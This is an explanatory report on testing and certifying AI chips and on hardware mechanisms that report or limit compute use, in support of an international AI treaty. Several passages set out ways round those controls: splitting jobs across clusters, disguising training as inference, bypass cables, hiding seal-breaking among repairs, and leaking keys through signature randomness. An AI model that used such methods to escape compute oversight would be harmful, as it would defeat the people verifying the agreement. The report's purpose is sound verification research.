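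The European Commission distinguishes three kinds of driving scenario: nominal (ordinary driving), critical (such as low sun dazzling a camera) and failure (a component breaks). Testing critical and failure scenarios helps engineers find weaknesses, but they can't simply add these tests to the nominal runs and apply the 3/*n* rule, because such scenarios are much more common in testing than on the road.

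Field monitoring can supply the missing frequencies and reveal situations that nobody thought to simulate. It also produces far more data. A fleet of 10,000 robotaxis that each drive 100 km a day would cover 400 million km in 400 days. But people are exposed to the failures it finds, so it can supplement tests before deployment but not replace them.

### Emulation and first silicon

Engineers can start testing a data-centre AI chip in simulated surroundings before the chip exists. They load the circuit description into an *emulator*, a cabinet of programmable chips that behave like the new design. They then connect the emulator to a real or simulated host computer, start the driver software and run small workloads.

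A typical emulator runs a large design at around a million clock cycles per second, compared with nearly two billion for a data-centre GPU, so emulating one second of GPU time takes about half an hour. An ordinary software simulation of the whole chip might run a hundred cycles a second and need more than seven months. Emulators respond too slowly for real network equipment, so engineers either simulate the network as well or add an adapter that stores messages until the emulator is ready.

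Emulation is good at finding logic errors and driver bugs while they are still cheap to fix. Engineers could use it to check whether a complete chip design blocks the unprivileged commands that NVIDIA's open-source accelerator accepts. Emulation reveals almost nothing about heat, voltage dips or manufacturing defects, because the emulator is different hardware from the chip.

Engineers can also simulate defects to see their effects. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) describes a campaign that injected faults into a production-class GPU's design at the level of individual logic gates, using more than three million simulator hours. Some faults turned results into zeros, infinities or invalid numbers. Among those that flipped bits, single-bit flips were a minority. Many reliability tests flip one bit at a time, so they may not imitate real defects well.

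When the first chips arrive from the foundry, engineers can run real workloads at full speed and compare the results with the emulator's. They repeat the tests at different voltages, temperatures and clock speeds to find where the chip starts to fail. These tests can expose problems that emulators do not model. In August 2024, for example, NVIDIA said it had changed a Blackwell mask because too few of the chips were usable.

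### Silent data corruption

Even if a design is correct and the first chips work, some later chips will have defects of their own. The worst defects cause *silent data corruption*, in which the chip gives a wrong result and no error message. Error-correcting memory doesn't prevent this when the fault is in the arithmetic circuits.

In *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing*, Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues (2025) estimate that about 1,000 in every million chips in Google's data centres silently corrupt data. The figure ranged from 318 to 1,857 per million across 11 computing platforms, and they consider these lower bounds because tests miss some bad chips. Meta (2025) reports a roughly similar rate of about one fault per thousand devices.

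A defective chip may work correctly for weeks. When Google's engineers added checks to thousands of training jobs on AI accelerators already known to be defective, the median chip produced about one wrong output every 45 days of checking (916,000 per billion hours). At that rate, the roughly 100 bad chips expected in a cluster of 100,000 accelerators would produce about two wrong results a day. This is a rough guess, since a few very bad chips could produce far more.

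In training runs, the errors appear as interruptions. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) cites six that Meta attributed to silent corruption in 54 days of training Llama 3, a language model, on about 16,000 GPUs. Google estimated one such event every week or two while training Gemini. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports 37 interruptions, 5.5% of the total, from numerical errors or silent corruption in a Meta job on about 32,000 GPUs. Engineers traced all 37 to seven servers, but each investigation took from several hours to several days. In one case, the values of 32 of the model's two trillion parameters had jumped by more than ten million.

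Screening before deployment catches only a small part of the problem. Mitra and colleagues give this breakdown for one widely used type of Google server.

| How Google found the defective machine | Share of defective machines |
| --- | --- |
| A few days of tests before deployment | 12% |
| Tests after deployment, in spare moments or during repairs | 29% |
| Investigation of crashes and other suspicious events | 49% |
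| Checks built into important software | 10% |

Some of the 88% found later were probably sound at first, so even a perfect test on delivery day would have missed them. Among the defective chips that Google sent back for detailed analysis, 29% failed manufacturers' tests they had previously passed. Manufacturers could not reproduce the fault in another 36%. Google did not choose these chips at random, so the percentages may not hold for all defects.

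The cloud company in Ma and colleagues' study runs a small language-model training job on each new server and compares the result with a known correct one. It repeats its tests whenever a customer returns a server. The researchers studied 15 servers that had failed, some of which had passed when first tested. When the researchers used the 15 to train another model, three servers made no errors in the main calculations checked, but on another, almost 3% of the values in one type of calculation were wrong.

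During pretraining, the errors made the model's parameters drift away from the correct ones. The loss (the usual measure of a model's mistakes) stayed close to that on a healthy server, so an operator who watched only the loss could easily miss the drift. During fine-tuning on some servers, however, the loss suddenly spiked, and in some cases the errors completely corrupted the model.

*LLM-PRISM* (2026) notes that training pushes chips so hard that it can activate weaknesses that factory screening would probably miss. *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) reports that one server corrupted a training run even though engineers had stress-tested every server before use. The engineers now compare hashes of data that should be identical on different machines.

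Longer and more varied tests find more defective machines. In *ITHICA*, Vavelidou, Fuller and colleagues (2026) modified ordinary programs to execute instructions twice and compare the answers. This works because many defects give different answers depending on what else the processor is doing. On more than 3,000 Google servers that were suspect or known to be defective, the new checks found 39% more defective machines than the standard checks in the same programs. Only one of the machines they analysed made errors in a test that repeated a single instruction. These were ordinary processors, so the improvement could be different on AI chips.

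Operators can also look for errors during training, but must accept some false alarms. *TrainSDC* (2026) describes a detector that caught 71% of injected faults in one small language model and 63% in another. It caught over 78% of faults that altered 100,000 values but fewer than 44% of those that altered ten. It raised one false alarm in 1,628 fault-free steps. At that rate, a large model that takes about 20 seconds per step, as in Meta's job, would have a false alarm about every nine hours. One of the small models had no false alarms in 814 steps, but by the 3/*n* rule its false-alarm rate could still be as high as about one in 270 steps, which is not reassuring for a run that lasts months.

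A standard should require operators to keep screening chips for defects after deployment. Meta tests its whole fleet every 45 to 60 days during maintenance and runs quicker tests alongside normal work. A certificate could require operators to test on a similar schedule, compare the results with known correct ones, and publish the number of defective chips.

### Testing a mechanism that limits a chip's use

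A *hardware-enabled mechanism* is a function built into or beside an AI chip that reports or limits how the chip is used. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) proposes a separate processor that monitors an accelerator from inside a tamper-resistant enclosure. The paper mentions a prototype that measures power use, but nobody appears to have published a realistic hardware-in-the-loop test of a complete mechanism, with training jobs, network faults and attempts to cheat.

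A hardware-in-the-loop trial would use real accelerators with the mechanism installed and simulate the rest of a large cluster and the server that issues permissions. The mechanism's decisions would affect the training job, which would in turn determine what the mechanism measured next.

Tests can measure the rate of *false blocks*, where the mechanism stops a permitted job. These would have to be extremely rare. Salpekar and colleagues report that a job on 100,000 GPUs already fails about every 18 minutes, or 80 times a day, and that restarting the usual way takes about ten minutes. To add no more than 1% to those failures, false blocks could occur at most 0.8 times a day across the cluster, or once per 125,000 GPU-days. By the 3/*n* rule, a trial would need 375,000 GPU-days without a false block to demonstrate this. That would take 1,000 GPUs slightly over a year, or 10,000 GPUs about five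 and a half weeks. The result would hold only for the kinds of job in the trial.

The harm from a false block depends on the response it triggers. Some versions of Petrie and Aarne's enclosure would permanently disable the accelerator if they detected tampering. If vibration or a rough repair set one off by mistake, it could destroy a $30,000 GPU, so engineers should test the enclosure separately with heat, shocks and ordinary maintenance.

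The trial should also measure slowdown by running the same jobs with and without the mechanism until the chips reach a steady temperature. Petrie and Aarne guess that developers would tolerate a cost increase of roughly 1–2% in typical circumstances, 5% if regulations required it, and 20% if leaders strongly supported the scheme. Slower communication between chips might matter more than slower arithmetic, and testing only one GPU would not reveal it.

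Testers should cut the power and the network at awkward moments, such as halfway through a firmware update or just before a permission expires. If the mechanism lets the chip continue without a connection, an owner can escape control by unplugging a cable, but if it stops the chip at once, a network fault could halt an entire data centre. A grace period is a reasonable compromise, but testers would then have to check that restarting the chip or setting back its clock doesn't renew the grace period. They should also check that a power cut doesn't erase the record of how much computing the chip has done.

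*Missed violations*, in which a forbidden job gets through, are the hardest to measure. Testers could run thousands of forbidden training jobs and count how many the mechanism catches. But the 3/*n* rule applies only if the runs resemble real use, and a cheat will look for a method that works. The owner might divide a large job among several clusters, disguise training as inference, or keep each chip just below a reporting threshold. A trial can therefore give a meaningful miss rate for careless violations, but not for deliberate ones. To test for those, a red team with the design documents would have to search for a way past the mechanism and should report the attack potential of the easiest method it found.

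## Certificates that rival states could both accept

A red team that finds no way past a hardware-enabled mechanism will reassure only people who trust that team. Suppose the United States and China agree to limit the training of very large AI models, and each installs small chips beside its accelerators to count and report how much computing they do. The US government would need to believe reports from chips in Chinese data centres, where Chinese engineers can open any machine. The Chinese government would need to be sure the same chips don't send out its companies' models or contain a hidden off switch. If either side designs and makes the chip alone, the other has good reason to distrust it.

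### How far existing certificates travel

The nearest existing model is the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement (CCRA), under which governments accept one another's product certificates without repeating the evaluation. The Common Criteria member list from January 2026 has 18 countries that issue certificates, including the United States, Germany, Japan and India, and 18 that only accept them. China, Russia and Taiwan were not on it. More countries may have joined since, because the organisers of the scheme's annual conference planned a signing ceremony for new members on 29 September 2026.

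A country that wants to issue certificates under the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement (CCRA) must first let other members watch it work. *302 CCRA-certificate approval* (2025), from Sweden's certification body CSEC, describes a "shadow certification" in which an audit team follows at least two evaluations on site. Existing issuers also go through periodic assessments. Rival states could copy this practice by watching each other's laboratories evaluate ordinary products before relying on those laboratories for anything sensitive.

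But for most products, members recognise each other's certificates only up to EAL2, a fairly low level at which evaluators don't see the source code or circuit description. The limit rises to EAL4 if the product meets a *collaborative protection profile*, which governments, vendors and laboratories from several countries have written together. Other member countries treat a certificate above EAL2 without such a profile as EAL2, under the rules in Common Criteria's *Certified Products*. Before 2014, members recognised certificates up to EAL4 with no shared profile, according to the testing company atsec (2014).

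They lowered the limit because they wanted results that different laboratories could repeat and compare. The CCRA Management Committee's 2012 *CCRA Vision Statement* gives the same reason for shared profiles, and the Japanese edition, *コモンクライテリア承認アレンジメント 運営委員会（MC） ビジョンステートメント*, adds that recognition should rest on a level that all members can achieve. Two countries objected to the EAL2 limit, understandably, since it leaves a lot of careful work unrecognised. But a government that accepts a foreign EAL6 certificate relies on the judgement of evaluators it did not choose, about design files it cannot see. Evaluators can also miss flaws, as they did with the one behind EUCLEAK, which went undetected through about 80 evaluations at a single laboratory.

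A recent certificate for a Chinese chip illustrates the limit. On 6 January 2026 the Dutch company TrustCB certified a secure chip from CEC Huada Electronic Design of Beijing at EAL6+, after a laboratory in Delft evaluated it. Countries in SOG-IS, an older European agreement, recognise such certificates up to EAL7, but under the CCRA the United States has to recognise this one only up to EAL2. The Chinese chipmaker was evidently willing to let a European laboratory examine its design in depth. However, it did so to win customers, and a state under inspection would not have that motive.

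Governments are also stepping back from certification. Britain stopped issuing certificates in 2019 because its cybersecurity agency thought evaluating individual products was becoming less relevant. In the EU, private companies took over from national bodies after 27 February 2026, when the transition to EUCC ended. The CCRA requires government supervision, so a national agency still has to license these companies and review each certificate that will carry the CCRA mark. A treaty would need something closer to the old arrangement, because neither state is likely to let a private company decide whether its rival is cheating.

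### How China certifies chips

China has the same criteria but is outside the arrangement. Its national standard GB/T 18336 is identical to ISO/IEC 15408, the text of Common Criteria, and another Chinese standard is identical to the accompanying evaluation method, according to atsec's *Update on the IT Security Standards in China*. American and Chinese evaluators could therefore describe a chip in the same terms and follow the same steps, but neither government has to accept the other's result.

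Cryptography is a bigger practical obstacle. China certifies commercial cryptographic products against its own standards, which specify Chinese algorithms such as SM2 for signatures and SM4 for encryption. SESEC, a European project that monitors Chinese standards, reports that the many domestic requirements make it difficult in practice for foreign companies to get certified. A jointly certified chip could sign every report twice, once with SM2 and once with an algorithm that the United States approves. The second signature would add little protection if that algorithm also used elliptic curves, as SM2 does, because one mathematical advance might break both.

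In May 2026 China published its first "secure and reliable" list for AI chips. The list names nine chips from seven Chinese makers, including Huawei's Ascend 310 and Ascend 910 (Li, 2026, *China Debuts First AI Chip Security List*). Two state-backed evaluation centres assessed the chips (MLex, 2026, *Huawei, Alibaba AI chips clear China security assessment*). Cambricon, a leading Chinese AI chipmaker, is not on the list, but it may not have failed the assessment. Tom's Hardware's *China certifies nine domestic AI chips for government procurement* cites an anonymous source who said that companies choose whether to submit their chips.

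The list is mainly useful to Chinese buyers, and Digitimes reports that it may help vendors qualify for public-sector projects. A foreign inspector would need to see the tests and the exact target of evaluation. The name "Ascend 910" alone would not identify the target precisely enough, since analysts have attributed different dies in that family to TSMC and to SMIC.

### A neutral body for manufacturing

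In an April 2026 proposal from Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, Ilhan and colleagues aim to extend verification to the factory in a way that even geopolitical competitors could accept. They model threats from design through manufacturing and identify the attacks that would do the most damage. They recommend several overlapping countermeasures, with stricter checks for critical chips. Neutral third parties would do the checking, using data-sharing methods that protect trade secrets.

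A foundry could let the neutral body's staff compare microscope images of the chips with the design file in a locked room at the plant. The rival state would learn only how many chips the staff examined and whether any differences remained unexplained. This would keep the foundry's process secret, but the rival would have to trust the staff's verdict.

The choice of staff would therefore matter a great deal, and a neutral country may be hard to find. The Netherlands has experienced certifiers, but it also restricts exports of chipmaking machines to China. A body with inspectors from both states seems more promising than one that relies on neutral staff, because each government's own engineers would take part in the inspections and could refuse to sign.

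### The guarantee processor

Petrie and Aarne call the separate processor in their enclosure a *guarantee processor*. It would be much simpler than the accelerator and would sit between it and the outside world, checking the instructions and data that go in and out. The whole arrangement is called a *flexible hardware-enabled guarantee*, or flexHEG. It is "flexible" because the states could later change its rules by updating its software.

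In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) write that the processor would make verifiable claims about the accelerator's past and future behaviour. A claim about the past might be a signed statement that the accelerator contributed a certain number of operations to a training job. A claim about the future requires enforcement. For example, the processor could guarantee that the accelerator will stop when it has used up an agreed allowance or its operating licence expires.

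Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, compares a guarantee processor with two other ways to count operations. One spreads thousands of small security blocks across the accelerator. Ten thousand blocks of 40,000 transistors each would use 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of those in an NVIDIA H100. An attacker would have to defeat many blocks, but none would have an enclosure around it. The other, which is the cheapest option, uses the performance counters already in GPUs, but engineers designed these for debugging, and firmware can access them. A guarantee processor is easier to protect physically than either, but it is a single point of failure, and Ansari finds no published estimate of how much it would slow the accelerator.

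Aarne and Petrie describe three ways for rival states to get a processor they both trust. The states could vet an existing design, create a new one together, or each supply a processor and require the two processors' outputs to match.

They doubt existing commercial designs, because companies hurry to release chips and plan for weaker attackers than a government. They prefer open designs such as OpenTitan and Caliptra, which anyone can study. They argue that keeping a design secret to hinder attackers would mostly keep out independent reviewers, because the main attackers would be the participating states, which would have the design anyway. This argument is convincing for a treaty, but less so for a commercial product whose attackers are ordinary criminals.

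Rival states may still distrust a published design. Aarne and Petrie mention long-standing speculation that the NSA planted subtle weaknesses in two published cryptographic standards, DES and Dual_EC_DRBG. They therefore want designers to justify each choice to the other side. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) recommends reviewing every design decision with the rival's experts, and suggests that AI systems could help scrutinise the software. Each state should presumably use its own AI for this. Formal proofs would settle many questions about the circuit and firmware, but nobody can prove that an enclosure resists drilling, so Aarne and Petrie think the enclosure may need a new joint design.

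Two processors in series would make cheating harder, because a state that controlled one could not falsify a report without the other detecting it. But if the accelerator stops whenever their outputs differ, either state could shut down the other's data centre by making its own processor give a wrong answer. A first treaty would be easier to accept if the processors only reported the mismatch and people investigated it.

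### Watching the chips from outside

Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification for an AI agreement. One uses security features built into the accelerators and could give the most detailed view of what the chips are doing. But they conclude that this layer has "severe security challenges", such as suppliers that one side does not trust, and that states might have to replace insecure chips. They also list checking a scanned chip against its circuit description as an unsolved problem. The physical attacks on confidential computing are another reason for caution.

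This criticism applies less directly to the guarantee processor. Baker and colleagues treat flexHEGs as a kind of *network tap*, a separate device that intercepts data travelling between accelerators. Engineers could add some taps to existing servers and design them purely for security, but the strongest versions would require new hardware next to the accelerator.

A tap records a job's traffic, and the owner declares which code and data the job used. Inspectors then rerun randomly chosen parts of the job on a small cluster that both states trust. If the results don't match the recording, the declaration was false or incomplete. Someone still has to build the trusted cluster and certify its chips, but that is a much smaller task.

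*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes putting taps on every wire that carries information between a cluster and the outside world, and having them compute hashes of the traffic. An auditor could later choose a moment and require the owner to send the original data from that moment to a secure facility. If its hash doesn't match the recorded one, the owner has supplied the wrong data. The auditor never has to see the rest of the traffic.

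Baker and colleagues' next layer uses sensors that measure physical quantities such as power. Suppose 10,000 GPUs drawing 1 kilowatt each use 7.2 million kilowatt-hours in 30 days. If the declared jobs account for only 6 million, the remaining 1.2 million could run about 1,670 GPUs all month. But a meter with a 1% error could miss 100 GPUs.

Power use is only a rough guide to what the chips are computing. Ansari reports that software has identified AI training with 95% accuracy from power, network and processor measurements, though nobody tried to fool it in those tests. Ansari found no published false-alarm rate for detecting training from power use alone.

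The other three layers are whistleblowers, staff interviews and intelligence agencies, which all rely on people. States could start with these because they need little new technology. Their effectiveness depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. Baker and colleagues think that all six layers could eventually provide meaningful evidence, but that owners could probably get around the technical ones until researchers make substantial progress. A treaty signed soon would therefore have to rely heavily on people, with chips and sensors providing supporting evidence.

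### A joint certification, step by step

Suppose the two states want 20,000 reporting chips, one for each GPU in a group of data centres. Each chip counts operations and signs a daily report, but cannot stop the GPU. It measures 4 mm², uses an old 65 nm process and costs $50. (The example and its figures are illustrative.)

| Step | What the states have to assume | How the assumption could fail |
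| --- | --- | --- |
| Agree on the design | Reviewers have stated every property that matters | The proofs are correct, but nobody thought to rule out a leak through power use |
| Witness the manufacture | Witnesses would notice a substitution | Someone changed the mask before it reached the plant |
| Select samples at random | Neither state can predict or influence the choice | The factory swaps chips after the draw |
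| Inspect and destroy samples | Inspectors recognise an altered chip | The change affects only doping, which the microscope does not show |
| Seal and install the rest | Nobody can open and restore the seal unnoticed, and all traffic passes the chip | The owner adds a second network cable that bypasses the chip |
| Re-inspect later | Inspectors arrive before the owner can hide anything | The owner delays the visit and replaces the opened machines |

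During design, engineers from both states agree on the circuit and firmware, leave out look-alike cells, and write proofs that each side checks on its own computers. Both keep a hash of the final layout, so neither can later substitute a different file.

Aarne and Petrie suggest locking the factory's machines so that they make only the approved design unless the overseers authorise a change. Each bloc would have a representative on site at all times, and cameras would cover the production line. Someone other than the manufacturer would test every chip, each at a randomly chosen site. To corrupt a batch, an attacker would have to defeat the on-site monitoring, the testers and the random assignment.

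The factory numbers the chips from 0 to 19,999. To select one at random, each state secretly picks a number in that range, adds a long random string and publishes a hash of the two together. Then both reveal their numbers. If one picked 13,482 and the other 9,751, the total is 23,233, and subtracting 20,000 gives chip 3,233. The hashes prevent either state from changing its number after seeing the other's, and the result is random as long as one of the two numbers was. In practice, the states would use much longer numbers and a public formula that turns the total into a list of chips. A state could still refuse to reveal its number if it disliked the likely result, so the treaty should count a refusal as a violation.

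**Inspection.** If 1% of the chips are altered, a state must sample 299 to have a 95% chance of including at least one altered chip, by the formula given earlier. If each state takes its own 299, they destroy 598 chips worth about $30,000 in total, roughly the price of one GPU. Aarne and Petrie suggest sampling about one device in 1,000. That would give a 63% chance of catching at least one of 1,000 altered devices, but here it would mean testing only 20 chips, with an 18% chance of including at least one of 200 altered ones.

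Microscope time is a tighter constraint than the number of chips. At the rate of the 65 nm inspection in 2023, imaging one chip would take about 50 hours, and imaging 299 would occupy ten microscopes for two months and produce nearly 4,000 false alarms. The inspectors could instead image a few chips completely to check for a change in the mask, and use a quicker method to check the rest for substitutes.

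A sample of this size suits a rule about large training runs, because 200 undetected chips would be a small fraction of the roughly 16,000 GPUs Meta used to train Llama 3. It offers much less protection against model theft because, as Aarne and Petrie point out, someone smuggling a model out of the protected system may need to compromise only one device.

**Installation.** The remaining 19,402 chips travel in tamper-evident packaging to randomly chosen machines. Technicians from both states install them and seal each chip and its connection to the GPU under a coating with a random pattern, which both teams photograph. Ansari argues that such hardware should aim to reveal tampering, as nuclear inspectors' seals do, because absolute protection against a government is unrealistic. This standard is sensible, but it works only if inspectors return to check for tampering.

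If the owner has tampered with 1% of the chips, inspectors who return every three months to check 100 random machines have about a 98% chance of checking at least one tampered chip within a year. Aarne and Petrie would also require devices to log when they were off, and owners to explain the gaps. Cameras in the data centre could make secret work harder between visits.

A data centre's owner could hide tampering among routine repairs. At the failure rate of Meta's 100,000-GPU job, 20,000 GPUs would have about 16 interruptions a day. If a tenth of those required somebody to break a seal, there would be nearly 600 broken seals a year. The data centre should keep sealed spares, and technicians should hand over every removed part for inspection. The treaty also has to specify what happens when nobody can explain a broken seal.

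### Cost and delay

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) warns that security hardware will add costs for research, testing and parts. In an illustration by Aarne and Petrie, having each bloc supply its own processor raises the added cost from 5% to 10% of the AI chip's price. On a $30,000 GPU, the cost would rise from $1,500 to $3,000, or by $150 million for a cluster of 100,000. They don't think this would rule out the approach, but 10% is twice what they guessed developers would tolerate under ordinary regulation, so it would need stronger political support. A chip that only reports should be cheaper.

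Delay may be harder to overcome than cost. Ansari cites an estimate that counting mechanisms built into AI chips would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely, or five and a half to eight years in total. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts the lead time for adding a secure processor and enclosure to existing chips or servers at one to three years. This favours adding hardware to existing machines, even if the result is less elegant. Governments could also pay for design and testing before they agree on a treaty, since most of that work doesn't depend on the treaty's exact rules.

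### Secrets

States may refuse inspections because they fear spying, but *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) argues that they have accepted similar risks before. Nearly all states agreed to tell the International Atomic Energy Agency where their nuclear energy facilities are, and the United States and the Soviet Union let each other's inspectors stand close to sensitive missiles and warheads.

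The arms-control precedent helps with the location of data centres and with visits, but less with the chip itself. A device on a network could copy an AI model, whereas a visitor cannot carry off a warhead. The owner can reduce this danger by keeping the reporting chip off any network. The owner would then receive each report directly from the chip and could read it before passing it on.

Even a readable report can carry a hidden message in its digital signature. Gustavus Simmons, a cryptographer at Sandia National Laboratories, showed how in the 1980s. Many signature algorithms, including the one in the YubiKey, use a new random number for each signature. A compromised chip could try random numbers, about 256 on average, until the last eight bits of the signature's public value *r* matched eight bits of a secret. The signature would still be valid, and the owner would see nothing wrong.

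At one report a minute, a chip could leak a 256-bit encryption key in 32 minutes. Leaking a trillion-byte model would take about 1.9 million years, so the danger is to keys and other short secrets. At one report a day, leaking the key would take 32 days, and the owner could prevent this by changing it every week. Some signature methods, including a common form of RSA, allow only one valid signature for each message, which closes this channel. NIST's post-quantum signatures don't have that property, which is a good reason to limit how often the chip reports and to keep it away from secrets it doesn't need.

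### Unequal access to foundries

The most advanced foundries are in Taiwan, South Korea and the United States, and China cannot freely use them. A Chinese official could reasonably object that a scheme based on advanced chips would let America's partners make the hardware used to police China.

A small reporting chip avoids much of this problem because factories in both blocs can make it on an older process. Each state could make one of two processors connected in series, so neither would have to trust the other's foundry. Aarne and Petrie add that other countries could trust the pair as long as the two blocs didn't collude. A third country could not easily rule out collusion, so one with a lot at stake might still want to inspect samples itself.

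Accelerators are more difficult because the treaty would not limit a state's training if that state could make GPUs in secret. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* therefore expects that inspectors would have to monitor all relevant fabs and that an international body would register all powerful AI chips. Both blocs would have to open their most valuable factories to inspectors, and the state with fewer chips might suspect that the register would make its disadvantage permanent.

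A treaty could offer that state something in return, such as foreign accelerators that carry the reporting chip. The supplier would gain some assurance about how the buyer used them, and the buyer would get chips that export controls now deny it. But the buyer would depend on the supplier for repairs and replacements, so it would probably keep its own foundries running, and inspectors would still need access to those foundries. Ansari warns that chip manufacturing will become less concentrated. Each new advanced fab outside the agreement would make the register less complete.
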